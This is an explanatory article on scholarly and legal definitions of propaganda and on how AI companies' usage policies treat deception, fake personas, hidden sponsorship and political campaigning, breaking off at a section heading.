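# Definitions of propaganda and how AI content policies apply them

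## What do propaganda, persuasion and disinformation mean?

Propaganda is organised communication that aims to move a public towards its maker's goals. Governments, parties, churches, companies and protest movements have all produced it, and scholars have argued for about a century over whether it must also deceive people or bypass their reason. The question has had practical consequences since companies began selling large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write a persuasive essay or a thousand variants of a campaign message in minutes. The companies' usage policies, which are contract terms restricting what customers may do with a model, forbid some political writing and allow the rest. Much of the vocabulary in these policies is older than the technology, and readers need to know what the words have meant because one definition of propaganda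 includes every election leaflet while another includes only the misleading ones.

### From a church office to a term of blame

The word "propaganda" comes from the Congregatio de Propaganda Fide, a group of cardinals that Pope Gregory XV put in charge of the Catholic missions in 1622. It then meant something close to preaching or education, as the philosopher Ross recounts in *Understanding Propaganda* (2002). Later writers used it for any scheme for spreading a doctrine, still without implying disapproval.

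The First World War changed that. Each warring nation set up bureaus to put out its own view of events, and Young wrote in the *Source Book For Social Psychology* (1927) that this introduced Americans to propaganda "on a broad scale". In *Propaganda* (1928), the public relations adviser Edward Bernays quoted a complaint from *Scientific American* that the word had taken on a "decidedly sinister complexion" during the war. The magazine also noticed that people who argue for a cause think of themselves as stating plain truths but call it propaganda when their opponents do the same, a habit that has lasted.

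The bad sense now dominates in English. In *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, Bonard, Contesi and Marques (2024) used a word-association tool on a large collection of general reading and found that the words most closely associated with "propaganda" were "nazi", "nazis" and "hitler". The neutral sense survives elsewhere. In Spanish, "propaganda electoral" is ordinary election advertising, and Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, points out that left-wing activists have long called their own leaflets propaganda without meaning to admit any wrongdoing. A rule that uses the word without defining it therefore leaves readers to choose between two meanings.

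### The older definitions

The political scientist Harold Lasswell (1927), in *The Theory of Political Propaganda*, defined propaganda as "the management of collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols". For Lasswell, an attitude is a tendency to act on certain values, and a significant symbol is anything with a standard meaning inside a group, such as a clenched fist or a pungent phrase. His definition does not require a lie or a trick. Lasswell noted that some propaganda groups work in secret while others invite publicity.

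Lasswell distinguished propaganda from education and deliberation. Education passes on techniques, such as spelling or operating a lathe, while propaganda creates dispositions to value things. People who deliberate look for the answer to a problem without favouring one in advance, while a propagandist already has an answer and wants others to accept it. Lasswell admitted that the most subtle propaganda looks very much like disinterested deliberation, and thought only the extremes were easy to tell apart. In his account, a propagandist also has to treat each person as a standard member of some group, whereas a psychiatrist can work with a patient's private meanings. A chatbot that talks with one person for weeks does not have that limit, so Lasswell's definition fits mass-produced posts better than long private conversations.

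Bernays defined propaganda broadly as "an organized effort to spread a particular belief or doctrine", and modern propaganda more narrowly as a "consistent, enduring effort to create or shape events" to influence how the public relates to an enterprise, idea or group. His examples included building a cathedral, marketing a film and electing a president. He counted four of the eight important stories on the front page of one day's *New York Times* as propaganda, including a report from Secretary Hoover on the American standard of living. He held that propaganda was good or bad depending on the merit of its cause and the correctness of its information. Bernays sold this service for a living and had reason to defend it, but the distinction between what propaganda is and whether it is wrong does not depend on his motive.

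The Institute for Propaganda Analysis took the opposite attitude to the trade. Edward Filene, a department-store owner, paid for its founding in New York in 1937, and it set out to teach Americans to recognise propaganda when they met it. Its best-known product, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), lists seven devices:

- Name calling: giving a person or idea a bad label, such as "red" or "fascist", so that the audience rejects it without looking at the evidence.
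- Glittering generalities: tying a programme to words everyone approves of, such as "freedom" or "the American way".
- Transfer: borrowing the authority of something people revere, for instance by drawing Uncle Sam in favour of a budget.
- Testimonial: having a respected person or body recommend the thing.
- Plain folks: presenting a leader as an ordinary neighbour who pitches hay and goes fishing.
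- Card stacking: omission, distortion, half-truths and outright lies.
- Band wagon: telling people that everyone else has already joined.

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis explained that the devices work because they appeal to emotion rather than reason, but it left this out of its formal definition. That definition, printed in its first collected volume, covers any expression of opinion or action that someone deliberately designs to influence others towards a predetermined end (Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1938). Ross objects that this includes a parent telling a child to go to bed. In the same volume, the Institute held that freedom of speech "necessarily means freedom to propagandize", and of the three responses it could see (suppression, counter-propaganda and analysis) it chose analysis. The broad definition was workable for this purpose, because a definition that only starts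 a classroom discussion can be looser than one used to prohibit speech.

The devices' initial popularity was brief. *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) reports that Clyde Miller, a journalist and teacher at Columbia University, wrote them up from lecture material, and that within a few years about a million schoolchildren were learning the Institute's methods. As the Second World War approached, critics who wanted the public to rally against Hitler complained that the list encouraged suspicion of everyone and could not separate good propaganda from bad. Social scientists also objected that the seven categories overlap, which makes the devices hard to count. Both problems have outlasted the Institute, since computer scientists now train software on datasets that label similar propaganda techniques.

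In *Propaganda*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul shifted the focus from single messages to the society that receives them. Ellul argued that propaganda cannot succeed if it attacks a society's basic myths and presuppositions, and that all effective propaganda expresses beliefs that opposing political camps already share. In a passage that Hyska quotes, Ellul rejects the idea that propaganda exists to change opinions and says that modern propaganda provokes action, making a person "cling irrationally" to a course of conduct. Propaganda can do this with accurate facts.

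*Propaganda and Persuasion*, the standard modern textbook by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, first published in 1986, defines propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions and direct behaviour to get a response that serves the propagandist. This self-serving aim is the main difference from persuasion, which the book describes as an exchange that tries to meet the needs of both sides. The distinction is hard to apply because campaigners who want votes usually believe that their voters will benefit too.

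### What the philosophers dispute

Of these definitions, only Ellul's clearly explains why "propaganda" should be an accusation. Ross tried to explain this by arguing that propaganda carries an "epistemically defective" message, meaning one that is false or inappropriate, or that connects to other beliefs in a misleading or unwarranted way. The sender must also intend to persuade a socially significant group on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause. Ross did not define the fault as lying, because many propagandists believe what they say, or as appealing to emotion, because feelings are often reasonable and a clever propagandist can work with arguments alone.

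Under this "epistemic merit" model, a true statement can count as propaganda. Ross gives the example of Bayer aspirin, whose maker advertised that no aspirin had been proven more effective. This was accurate, since all aspirin is equally effective, but it left buyers thinking that Bayer's was the best. Ross's political example is a television advertisement from Jesse Helms's 1990 Senate campaign against Harvey Gantt, who is Black. White hands crumpled a rejection letter while a voice told viewers that they had been the best qualified but that the job had to go to a minority because of a quota. Gantt had publicly opposed racial quotas. Ross argues that no sentence in the advertisement was strictly false, but that it led viewers to think Gantt supported quotas.

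The model's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much a message must omit to be defective, and almost any political message leaves something out. Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, instead distinguish the two by their rhetorical strategies. Ross accepts that judgements will sometimes be tentative and holds that critics must show how a particular piece misleads, not just apply the label.

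Bonard, Contesi and Marques defend the model with two additions. First, the persuasion must serve direct political ends. Otherwise a ministry that has schools teach Newton's physics, which Einstein superseded, would be a propagandist. Second, a message counts as propaganda only if its producers knew or should have known that it was defective. They imagine a politician who carefully studies the United Nations climate panel's report in 2022 and repeats its forecast in a speech. The speech does not become propaganda if scientists overturn the forecast in 2087. This second condition is sensible but hard to apply, because it depends on what the speaker knew, which nobody can tell from the text.

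Jason Stanley (2015), in *Propaganda Defined*, a chapter of the book *How Propaganda Works*, argues that propaganda need not be false or insincere. A non-Muslim American politician who announces, "There are Muslims among us," says something true in order to spread fear. Stanley argues that the sentence need not express the false claim that Muslims are dangerous, because the audience may already believe it, and that the fear the sentence conveys is neither true nor false. To show that propaganda can be sincere, he cites Hitler, who believed his own claims about Jews and also used them strategically. Victor Klemperer, a Jewish scholar who lived through the Nazi period, recalled a student who dismissed those claims as being there only "for propaganda purposes", wrongly assuming that propagandists do not mean what they say.

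Stanley then divides propaganda by what it does to the ideal it invokes. Supporting propaganda appeals to an ideal and tends to advance it by emotional or other non-rational means. Examples include flag-waving that strengthens patriotism and frightening health warnings on cigarette packets. Undermining propaganda appeals to an ideal but tends to erode it, as when American politicians invoked law and order to defend a 100-to-1 sentencing disparity between crack and powder cocaine. Listeners miss the contradiction because of a flawed ideology they already hold. As a result, Stanley accepts, people will often be unable to tell at the time whether a contribution is propaganda, and calling it propaganda will always be a political charge.

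Critics think this account is too broad. Maitra (2016) argues in *Propaganda, Non-Rational Means, and Civic Rhetoric* that it includes people who merely argue badly. Stanley counts the civil rights march at Selma, whose leaders expected the press to show the marchers meeting violence, as acceptable propaganda. Bonard, Contesi and Marques object that sympathy for people who suffer brutality is a rational response, so the march does not fit Stanley's own account of non-rational means. This seems right about Selma. The objection is weaker for the cigarette packet, where an exaggerated fright may serve a purpose that almost everyone accepts.

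Hyska disputes an assumption that most of these accounts share, that propaganda works through some irrationality in its audience. One counterexample is "hard propaganda", which is so crude that nobody believes it. Official statements in Syria under Hafiz al-Assad called him the country's "premier pharmacist" and credited him with 99.2 per cent of the vote. On the reading Hyska adopts, the regime was showing that it could fill the media with absurdities and make people repeat them, and did not expect anyone to believe them. On this reading, a citizen who concluded that such a state could also crush dissent was reasoning well from good evidence. The other counterexample is the anarchists' "propaganda by the deed". At a protest in Berne in 1877, police attacked marchers who carried a red flag. Swiss workers who saw this had good reason to doubt that they enjoyed every freedom.

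A defender of the irrationality test can refuse to call these cases propaganda. Hyska answers that the resulting concept would belong to the philosophy of action, or perhaps to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and would bear on politics only occasionally. People are irrational about many things unrelated to politics, and a theory of propaganda ought to pick out something political, such as an effect on how groups organise and act together. Hyska does not give a full definition in this paper, so the argument casts doubt on the test without fully replacing it. Hard propaganda still matters for any rule about machine-written text, because somebody who floods a forum with praise of a ruler may silence its users even if no reader believes the praise.

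### Six tests

Six separate conditions run through these definitions:

- Intent: somebody means to influence an audience.
- Falsity: the message is false or misleading.
- Hidden source: the audience cannot see who is really behind it.
- Bypassing reason: the message works without engaging people's judgement.
- Organisation or scale: an organised effort stands behind it, or it addresses a group rather than a single person.
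- Political aim: it serves a political institution, cause or purpose.

| Definition | Intent | Falsity | Hidden source | Bypassing reason | Organisation or scale | Political aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasswell | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Bernays | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Institute for Propaganda Analysis | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ellul | usually | no | no | yes | yes | no |
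| Jowett and O'Donnell | yes | no | no | partly | yes | no |
| Ross | yes | false or misleading | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stanley | no | no | no | yes | public speech | yes |

Ellul's entry includes the word "usually" because he also described a diffuse propaganda that spreads a way of life without anyone directing it. Jowett and O'Donnell refer to manipulating cognitions but do not say that propaganda must bypass reason. Stanley's entry under political aim covers only political propaganda, because his wider account also includes some advertising.

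None of the definitions in the table requires a hidden source, and only Ross's requires anything like falsity. A rule that forbids only deception or concealed authorship will therefore allow much of what these writers call propaganda.

### White, grey and black propaganda, and the neighbouring terms

Concealment matters in a different classification, which sorts propaganda by its source and accuracy. In Jowett and O'Donnell's version, white propaganda identifies its source correctly and tends to be accurate. Black propaganda hides its source or credits a false one, and spreads lies and fabrications. Grey propaganda falls between the two. The audience may or may not learn its true source, and its accuracy is uncertain. Voice of America, which broadcast openly for the United States government during the Cold War, is a common example of white propaganda. Radio Free Europe was grey because it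 presented itself as the work of private American donors while the CIA secretly funded it.

Propaganda can disguise its source and still report many facts accurately, although the scale assumes that honesty about the source and honesty about the facts go together. In 1943 British propagandists set up Soldatensender Calais, a radio station that posed as a German forces broadcaster and mixed rumours with a great deal of accurate news, because accuracy attracted listeners. People usually class it as black propaganda because it disguised its source. It therefore helps to consider the two kinds of honesty separately when classifying terms related to propaganda.

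Persuasion is the intentional use of communication, honest or not, to change what someone believes or does. Political advocacy is persuasion that openly argues for or against a candidate, party, law or political cause, and it is usually one-sided. Voter targeting means using data about particular people or groups to choose or adapt a political message for them. The message may be true. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement. It can happen between two people and need not involve politics.

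Misinformation covers false or misleading claims whatever the intention, and disinformation covers those made with an intent to deceive or harm. A woman who tells her neighbours online that the polling station closes at six, when it closes at eight, is spreading misinformation if she has misread the notice. If she knows the right time and wants to keep them from voting, it is disinformation. Bonard, Contesi and Marques add that disinformation mostly works through statements, whereas propaganda often works without them. Leni Riefenstahl's film of the 1934 Nazi rally, *Triumph of the Will*, for example, glorifies its subject through camera work.

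Now suppose the woman works for a foreign ministry and runs fifty accounts under invented names. This is an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion or politics that usually hides who is behind it. It is still one if all fifty accounts give the correct closing time and merely praise a candidate. Social media companies use a related term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them. Both terms apply because of how the accounts are run, not whether the posts are true. If the accounts pose as local residents who each reached the same view on their own, the practice is also astroturfing, which makes organised support look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people.

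### Two attempts to use the word in American law

Lawmakers and officials have had to apply the word "propaganda" to real cases. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who work in the United States for foreign governments and other foreign principals to register. In 1942, Congress amended the Act to define "political propaganda". The definition covered, among other things, any communication that could reasonably be expected to influence the American public about a foreign government's interests or policies, or about the foreign policy of the United States. Agents who distributed such material, whether true or false, had to label it with their own identity and their principal's, and file copies with the Justice Department.

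The Supreme Court considered the definition in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). In 1983 the Justice Department had classed three films from the National Film Board of Canada, one about nuclear war and two about acid rain, as political propaganda. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show them but feared that voters would punish him for exhibiting "propaganda". The Court upheld the Act by five votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that Congress had used the term neutrally, that it covered accurate as well as misleading advocacy, and that the law did not stop anyone from seeing the films or adding an explanation. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought it unrealistic to treat the label as neutral when the public hears it as a condemnation. Congress later moved closer to Blackmun's view of the word, and in 1995 it replaced "political propaganda" in the Act with "informational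 materials". The Act had classed material as propaganda by its subject and foreign principal, and its remedy was disclosure.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, bases its test for "covert propaganda" on disclosure alone. Since 1951 Congress has regularly barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised, but it has never defined the phrase. The GAO interprets the ban as covering, among other things, covert propaganda, meaning material that an agency prepares and circulates while hiding its role from the audience.

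In 2004 the GAO applied this to video packages from the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The packages promoted a new drug benefit and looked like finished news reports, with a narrator who signed off like a correspondent. The GAO found a violation because viewers, unlike the television stations, did not know where the videos came from. Justice Department lawyers objected that purely factual material that advocates nothing cannot be propaganda, but the GAO maintained that the missing attribution was what mattered. It reached a similar result in 2015 in a case involving the Environmental Protection Agency, which had written a first-person message about wanting clean water and had supporters post it from their own social media accounts at the same moment. Their followers could not tell that a federal agency had written it.

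The test is easier to apply than Ross's or Stanley's because investigators can establish who wrote something without judging whether it misleads. But it does not cover a government that misleads the public under its own name.

### One poster, several answers

Suppose the United States Treasury prints a poster in 1943 that shows a soldier in front of the flag. The text says that a war bond costs $18.75, the government will pay $25 for it after ten years, and the money helps equip soldiers like him. All of this is true, and the Treasury's name is at the bottom. The poster doesn't mention that rising prices may reduce what the $25 can buy.

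Lasswell would call the war bond poster propaganda, since he lists buying war bonds among the kinds of participation that propaganda promotes. Bernays would call the whole bond campaign propaganda and the poster a part of it, and he would consider the poster respectable if the cause was good and the figures were correct. The poster also fits the Institute for Propaganda Analysis's definition, and its flag is an example of transfer, one of the devices on the institute's list. Ellul would point to the act the poster is meant to prompt and the patriotism it relies on. Jowett and O'Donnell would class it as white propaganda if it belonged to a systematic campaign.

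Whether the philosophers would count the poster as propaganda depends on details. On Stanley's account, it is supporting propaganda if it persuades through the soldier and the flag, whereas a bare notice of the bond's terms would not be. The poster clearly meets three of Ross's four conditions, and it meets the fourth if its silence about prices gives buyers a false idea of what they will gain. Bonard, Contesi and Marques would also ask whether the Treasury knew, or should have known, that the silence would mislead buyers. Hyska offers no definition to apply, but would not excuse the poster just because a sensible person might decide to buy after seeing it.

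The Foreign Agents Registration Act would not have covered the Treasury's poster, because the Treasury is not an agent of a foreign principal. If such an agent had put up a poster in New York urging Americans to back a foreign government's war effort, the Act's old definition of propaganda would have covered it, even if the poster was accurate. The Treasury's poster is also not covert propaganda under the GAO's test, because it is signed. The same true sentences would be covert propaganda if the Treasury placed them in newspapers as letters from ordinary readers.

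## What deceptive uses do AI companies' policies forbid?

If the Treasury asked Claude to write those letters from ordinary readers, it would break the rules of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, though Anthropic has no rule against propaganda. The word does not appear in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026. It is also absent from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers Gemini, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, a chatbot the company launched when it was still called xAI. A company that used the word in a rule would have to choose among the disputed definitions. The companies write instead about deceit, impersonation, misleading claims and fake accounts.

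Second-hand accounts of these rules may differ from the policies themselves. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, says an OpenAI document from March 2026 contains a sentence against generating propaganda and creating fake social media profiles. OpenAI's current policy has no such sentence, and the company's changelog lists no revision between October 2025 and October 2026. A printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from November 2025 has the same short line on deceit as the current version.

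### Anthropic's rules on false information

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has two general sections on deception, which apply to every customer and subject, and a separate one on elections. The older general section, "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation", has four clauses.

Anthropic's broadest rule forbids customers to create or spread "deceptive or misleading information" about a person, group or organisation, or about events, laws, procedures or an institution's standards. The rule applies to falsity in a wide sense that includes true sentences that mislead, so it would probably cover the Bayer advertisement that Ross discussed. Anthropic has therefore in effect adopted something close to Ross's test, along with its difficulty over omissions.

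The heading refers to disinformation, but the word "misleading" does not require intent to deceive. If a woman misreads the notice at her polling station and has Claude write to her neighbours that it closes at six, the clause, read literally, covers her honest mistake. Google's nearest equivalent does not, because it applies to misleading claims about democratic processes only when somebody makes them "in order to deceive". Anthropic is unlikely to suspend her account, but she would be relying on the company's judgement rather than the policy's wording. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, did explicitly require intent in one of its misinformation clauses.

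A related clause covers false or misleading information about medicine, health or science, again without mentioning intent. Another forbids "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". This clause requires intent but not falsity, so it could cover true accounts of real conspiracies, such as a 1972 report that people close to the President were behind the Watergate burglary. Presumably Anthropic means unfounded narratives, though the clause doesn't include the word "unfounded".

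The remaining clause, on identity, forbids customers from impersonating real people or organisations, or creating fake personas, in order to attribute content falsely, mislead an audience about its origin or convince people that they are dealing with a human. To enforce it, a reviewer has to find out who was behind a message and who the audience was meant to think was behind it. That can take a lot of investigation, but the reviewer does not have to judge whether the message is right about vaccines or tariffs. Enforcing the clauses on misleading information does require judging what is true, and on contested subjects a company employee or a model will make that judgment.

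### The new section on deceptive campaigns

Until November 2026, Anthropic's rules on fake accounts and concealed authorship were spread across the parts of its policy on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains why the company gathered them into one section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Anthropic had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It had described these operations a month earlier in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The rules already prohibited this conduct, but readers had to piece them together. The new section covers both political and commercial deception, so Anthropic can act against a network of fake accounts without first deciding whether it has a political aim.

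The section has six clauses:

- Fake personas, accounts, media outlets and organisations, where the purpose is to mislead people about who is speaking, how widely a view is held, or whether they are dealing with a human. Anthropic's examples are sockpuppets (accounts under invented identities), astroturfing, fake reviews and bots that claim to be human. The triggers are a hidden source and intent.
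- Hidden sponsorship. Customers may not misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors a message intended to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers. This is close to the Government Accountability Office's test for covert propaganda, but it applies to private customers as well as to agencies.
- Networks of fake or "ostensibly independent" outlets, websites or accounts that distribute content so as to hide its common source.
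- Seeding the sources from which search engines and AI systems draw their answers with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence.
- Tools, systems and infrastructure for deceptive campaigns. What triggers this clause is the purpose of the tool, and nobody need have published a word with it.
- Marketing, selling or seeking funding for any of these things as a product or service.

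The clause on seeding deals with a newer practice than the others. A chatbot that searches the web may build its answer from several pages, and agreement among them looks like corroboration. A company that wants its mattress recommended can set up ten review sites under different names, all praising it. These sites can influence the chatbot's answer even if no person ever visits them. The clause covers them because the company presents them as unaffiliated, even if the mattress is excellent. It does not cover a company that publishes ten articles on its own website under its own name to try to rank higher.

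The clause on tools covers work that contains no persuasion, such as code that opens accounts and gives each one a biography. The words "designed to" matter because marketing agencies also use software that posts to many accounts on a schedule, and the same program could be used for ordinary marketing or for deception. A separate guide, Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, applies similar rules to agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Customers may not use them to automate influence operations, manipulate online polls or produce artificial likes and comments.

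None of the six clauses requires that a message be false, that an operation reach a minimum size, or that anyone be fooled. Fake reviews are among the examples, so even a small operation can break the rules. A test based on effect appears instead in the part of the policy on fraud, which prohibits products and services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". This is the closest Anthropic comes to the idea that propaganda bypasses reason, but because it applies to products and services, it would fit an app built to wear down its users better than a single frightening leaflet.

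This leaves a gap, because some of what the previous section's definitions cover involves little or no deception. Suppose a government fills a forum with absurd praise of its ruler and signs every post. It has hidden nothing, and if nobody believes the posts, it has hardly misled anyone. Hyska would still see political power at work, but Anthropic would probably have to rely on its rule against spam to act.

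Anthropic describes most of its 2026 changes as clarifications. An earlier Anthropic policy partly supports this, since it already prohibited "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns", deceptive reviews and posing as a human. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new text with the September 2025 version and counted the rule on search and AI sources as a new prohibition. Rijo also found that the new list of high-risk uses omits automatically generated content for outside publication, which previously required human review and a disclosure that AI had produced it. Publishers who run automated news sites under their real names therefore have fewer duties than before, although the ban on hiding behind invented outlets is more detailed.

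Consumer-facing chatbots built on Claude must tell users that they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

### How the other companies' rules compare

Two other companies explicitly mention false information in their policies. The *Usage Policy* of Mistral AI, a French developer, has a clause on misinformation, and Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, has one on disinformation. The table shows their wording alongside that of the other companies.

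| Company | False or misleading content | Fake identity or hidden source | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misleading information about people, events, laws, health or science | Fake personas, hidden sponsors, networks of outlets, seeded sources, and tools for these | Rarely for falsity, usually for hidden sources |
| OpenAI | "Deceit", with no definition | Impersonation; a person's likeness used without consent in ways that could confuse | Not stated |
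| Google | Misleading claims about expertise, democratic processes or harmful health practices | Undisclosed impersonation; passing off AI output as wholly human | Yes, in four clauses out of five |
| SpaceXSI | Material misrepresentation of documents, evidence or "other information" | Deceptive impersonation, fake accounts, false identities and endorsements | Partly, through words such as "deceptively" |
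| Mistral AI | False information about current events, health or science; harmful conspiracy theories | Impersonation and voice cloning without consent, in its terms for audio products | Not stated |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | Disinformation | Impersonation, output passed off as human, fake reviews and engagement | Implied by "disinformation" |

OpenAI's rule is by far the shortest. Its policy forbids using the company's services to "manipulate or deceive people", and the list that follows includes "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". It does not use the words "misinformation" or "disinformation". Fifty false accounts run by a foreign ministry would surely count as deceit. A single misleading paragraph might too, but the policy does not make clear how OpenAI would treat it. OpenAI's separate ban on election interference and the campaigning rules in its *Political campaigning restrictions*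 cover some of the political cases.

The company used to ban some kinds of product outright. Its changelog for February 2021 records that it had clarified "the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", which ruled out programs for writing posts even if the posts were honest. In October 2022 it moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach. Banning deceit rather than tweet generators allows many harmless products that the old rule excluded, but it is harder to apply because someone has to establish that a use is deceptive.

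Most of Google's rules on deception depend on intent. Its policy forbids impersonation, misleading claims of expertise, misleading claims about government or harmful health practices, and claims that a human alone created AI output, but only when the user acts "in order to deceive". The clause on frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions" doesn't add this condition, though it already describes the acts as deceptive. Requiring intent protects people who are honestly wrong, but it also makes violations harder to prove, because a propagandist who believes the claims has not set out to deceive anyone about the facts. If such a person runs fake accounts, Google can act on them only under the policy's general wording, since no clause mentions networks of accounts or hidden sponsors.

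SpaceXSI's policy does not ban misinformation by name. But it does ban "materially misrepresenting" documents, identities, endorsements, evidence "or other information", which could cover much of the same content, and "other information" has no obvious limit. The policy also requires users to be open about their use of AI and forbids them to remove watermarks or the embedded data that records where a file came from. These last rules protect evidence about a source, which investigators need to enforce the other rules.

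Mistral's wording puts the most emphasis on effect. The clause covers conspiracy theories "that can cause harm" and false information that undermines the integrity of a civic or political process, so a reviewer has to judge a claim's consequences as well as its truth. Mistral AI's terms for audio products list misinformation and disinformation separately, alongside impersonation and voice cloning without explicit consent.

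When people download a model and run it on their own machines, the wording of its rules may matter less than whether anyone can enforce them. Meta cannot see what someone does with a copy of Llama on a private computer, though its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 gives an email address for reporting violations. The Chinese developer DeepSeek attached conditions to its early downloadable models, including one against spreading verifiably false information to harm others. This condition was narrow because it required both provable falsity and a harmful aim. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no rules about content.

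On Microsoft's consumer services, the company's *Policies* apply the same rules on content and conduct whether a user or a generative AI application made the material. Business customers of its AI services have a separate code of conduct, which Microsoft says replaced earlier codes for generative AI, face recognition and synthetic speech.

### Satire, research and government customers

Satirists, novelists and people who study falsehood all write false things on purpose. Anthropic's only express exemption for them covers "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" and appears in its clause on impersonation and fake personas. The new section on deceptive campaigns has no such exemption, but hardly needs one, because an openly labelled parody does not mislead anyone about its origin.

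The clauses on misleading and unscientific information have no exemption either, which could affect legitimate requests. A novelist may want a convincing speech for a character who sells a fake cancer cure, and a computer scientist may want five hundred false rumours to test a program that detects them. A sensible reviewer would allow both because neither request is meant to mislead the public, but as worded, the clauses on health and science apply regardless of purpose. Anthropic does include a broader exemption in its section on surveillance, for journalism, content moderation and authorised security research.

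Google's exceptions are wider. The company may allow otherwise prohibited uses for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. The novelist and the computer scientist would both have a good case, although "may" leaves the decision to Google. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to particular partners for particular uses, sometimes under written terms. An institute might apply for one, but a novelist probably would not.

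Anthropic and OpenAI may relax their rules for some government work. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate. When it announced such exceptions in 2024, it said that these customers would still be bound by its ban on disinformation campaigns. The present policy does not repeat that assurance. OpenAI must review and approve any use of its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and it lists these fields as an example of where it may grant exceptions. Approved customers must still follow its principles on human judgement, mass domestic surveillance and the evasion of oversight, but OpenAI does not list covert persuasion of foreign audiences among them. The public rules do not show whether either company has permitted a government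 to do deceptive work, which matters because governments have produced much of the propaganda that scholars study.

### Are the rules too vague?

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama reviewed the rules for six chatbots in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), written for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They concluded that the companies' rules on misinformation and hate speech were too vague and too broad to meet the standards of international human rights law. Under that law, a restriction on speech must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids and necessary for a legitimate purpose.

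The objection has some force against the current wording, since Anthropic's policy does not define "misleading" and OpenAI's does not define "deceit". Official views of what is false also change. Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made in February 2021 and stopped in May, as the United States government was re-examining the origin of the virus. A user could not have predicted either decision from a ban on false scientific information. The usual answer is that human rights law binds states and that a private company may choose its customers. This is legally correct, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs a capable model for political writing, since only a few companies make the best models and most of them have similar rules.

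The companies' own explanations address part of the complaint. Anthropic accepted in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that its earlier ban on all lobbying and campaign content had limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. It narrowed the ban to uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved targeting voters. OpenAI writes that it updates its rules so that they are not "overly restrictive", and it lets users appeal. Google rewrote its policy in December 2024 in simpler language with more examples, and stated in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite changed neither the rules nor their enforcement.

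Anthropic's change addressed the criticism that its rules were too broad, but it may have made them vaguer. The ban on all campaign content was easy to understand. The narrower rule lets campaigners do far more, but they have to guess what Anthropic will consider deceptive. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because influence operations could use a precise list of forbidden tricks to find ones it doesn't cover.

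How much the vagueness matters depends on what happens to users who misread a policy. Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation. As Rijo noticed, it now reserves the right to act if it suspects one, although it has added a warning as a possible response. It also tells users that a blocked reply does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. Google's published procedure has a higher threshold. Google states in its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that it notifies users once it has confirmed a violation, that repeated violations may lead to account restrictions, and that users can appeal these restrictions.

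The complaint is weaker against rules on fake identity and hidden sources. Someone who runs twelve accounts under invented names knows that they are doing so, and does not need a definition of truth to see what the rule forbids. Hidden sponsorship is less clear. Suppose a trade association pays for a study, has Claude draft a newspaper article about it, and persuades a professor who agrees with every word to sign the article. If the article never mentions the funding, Anthropic could say that the association intentionally concealed its sponsorship. If the article only links to the study, which acknowledges the funding on its last page, it is uncertain whether that counts as concealment, because the policy does not specify how prominent a disclosure must be.

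## How do the policies separate political advocacy from prohibited campaigning?

If the trade association printed its own name above the article, it would satisfy Anthropic's rule on hidden sponsorship, but it might still break OpenAI's rules, which ban lobbying even when it is done openly. Both companies forbid deception in politics. They differ most clearly over a campaign that wants a model to write thousands of truthful, signed messages. OpenAI forbids this because of the scale. Anthropic has generally allowed it since November 2026, because its rules on politics are now mostly about deception.

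### How OpenAI came to draw the line at scale

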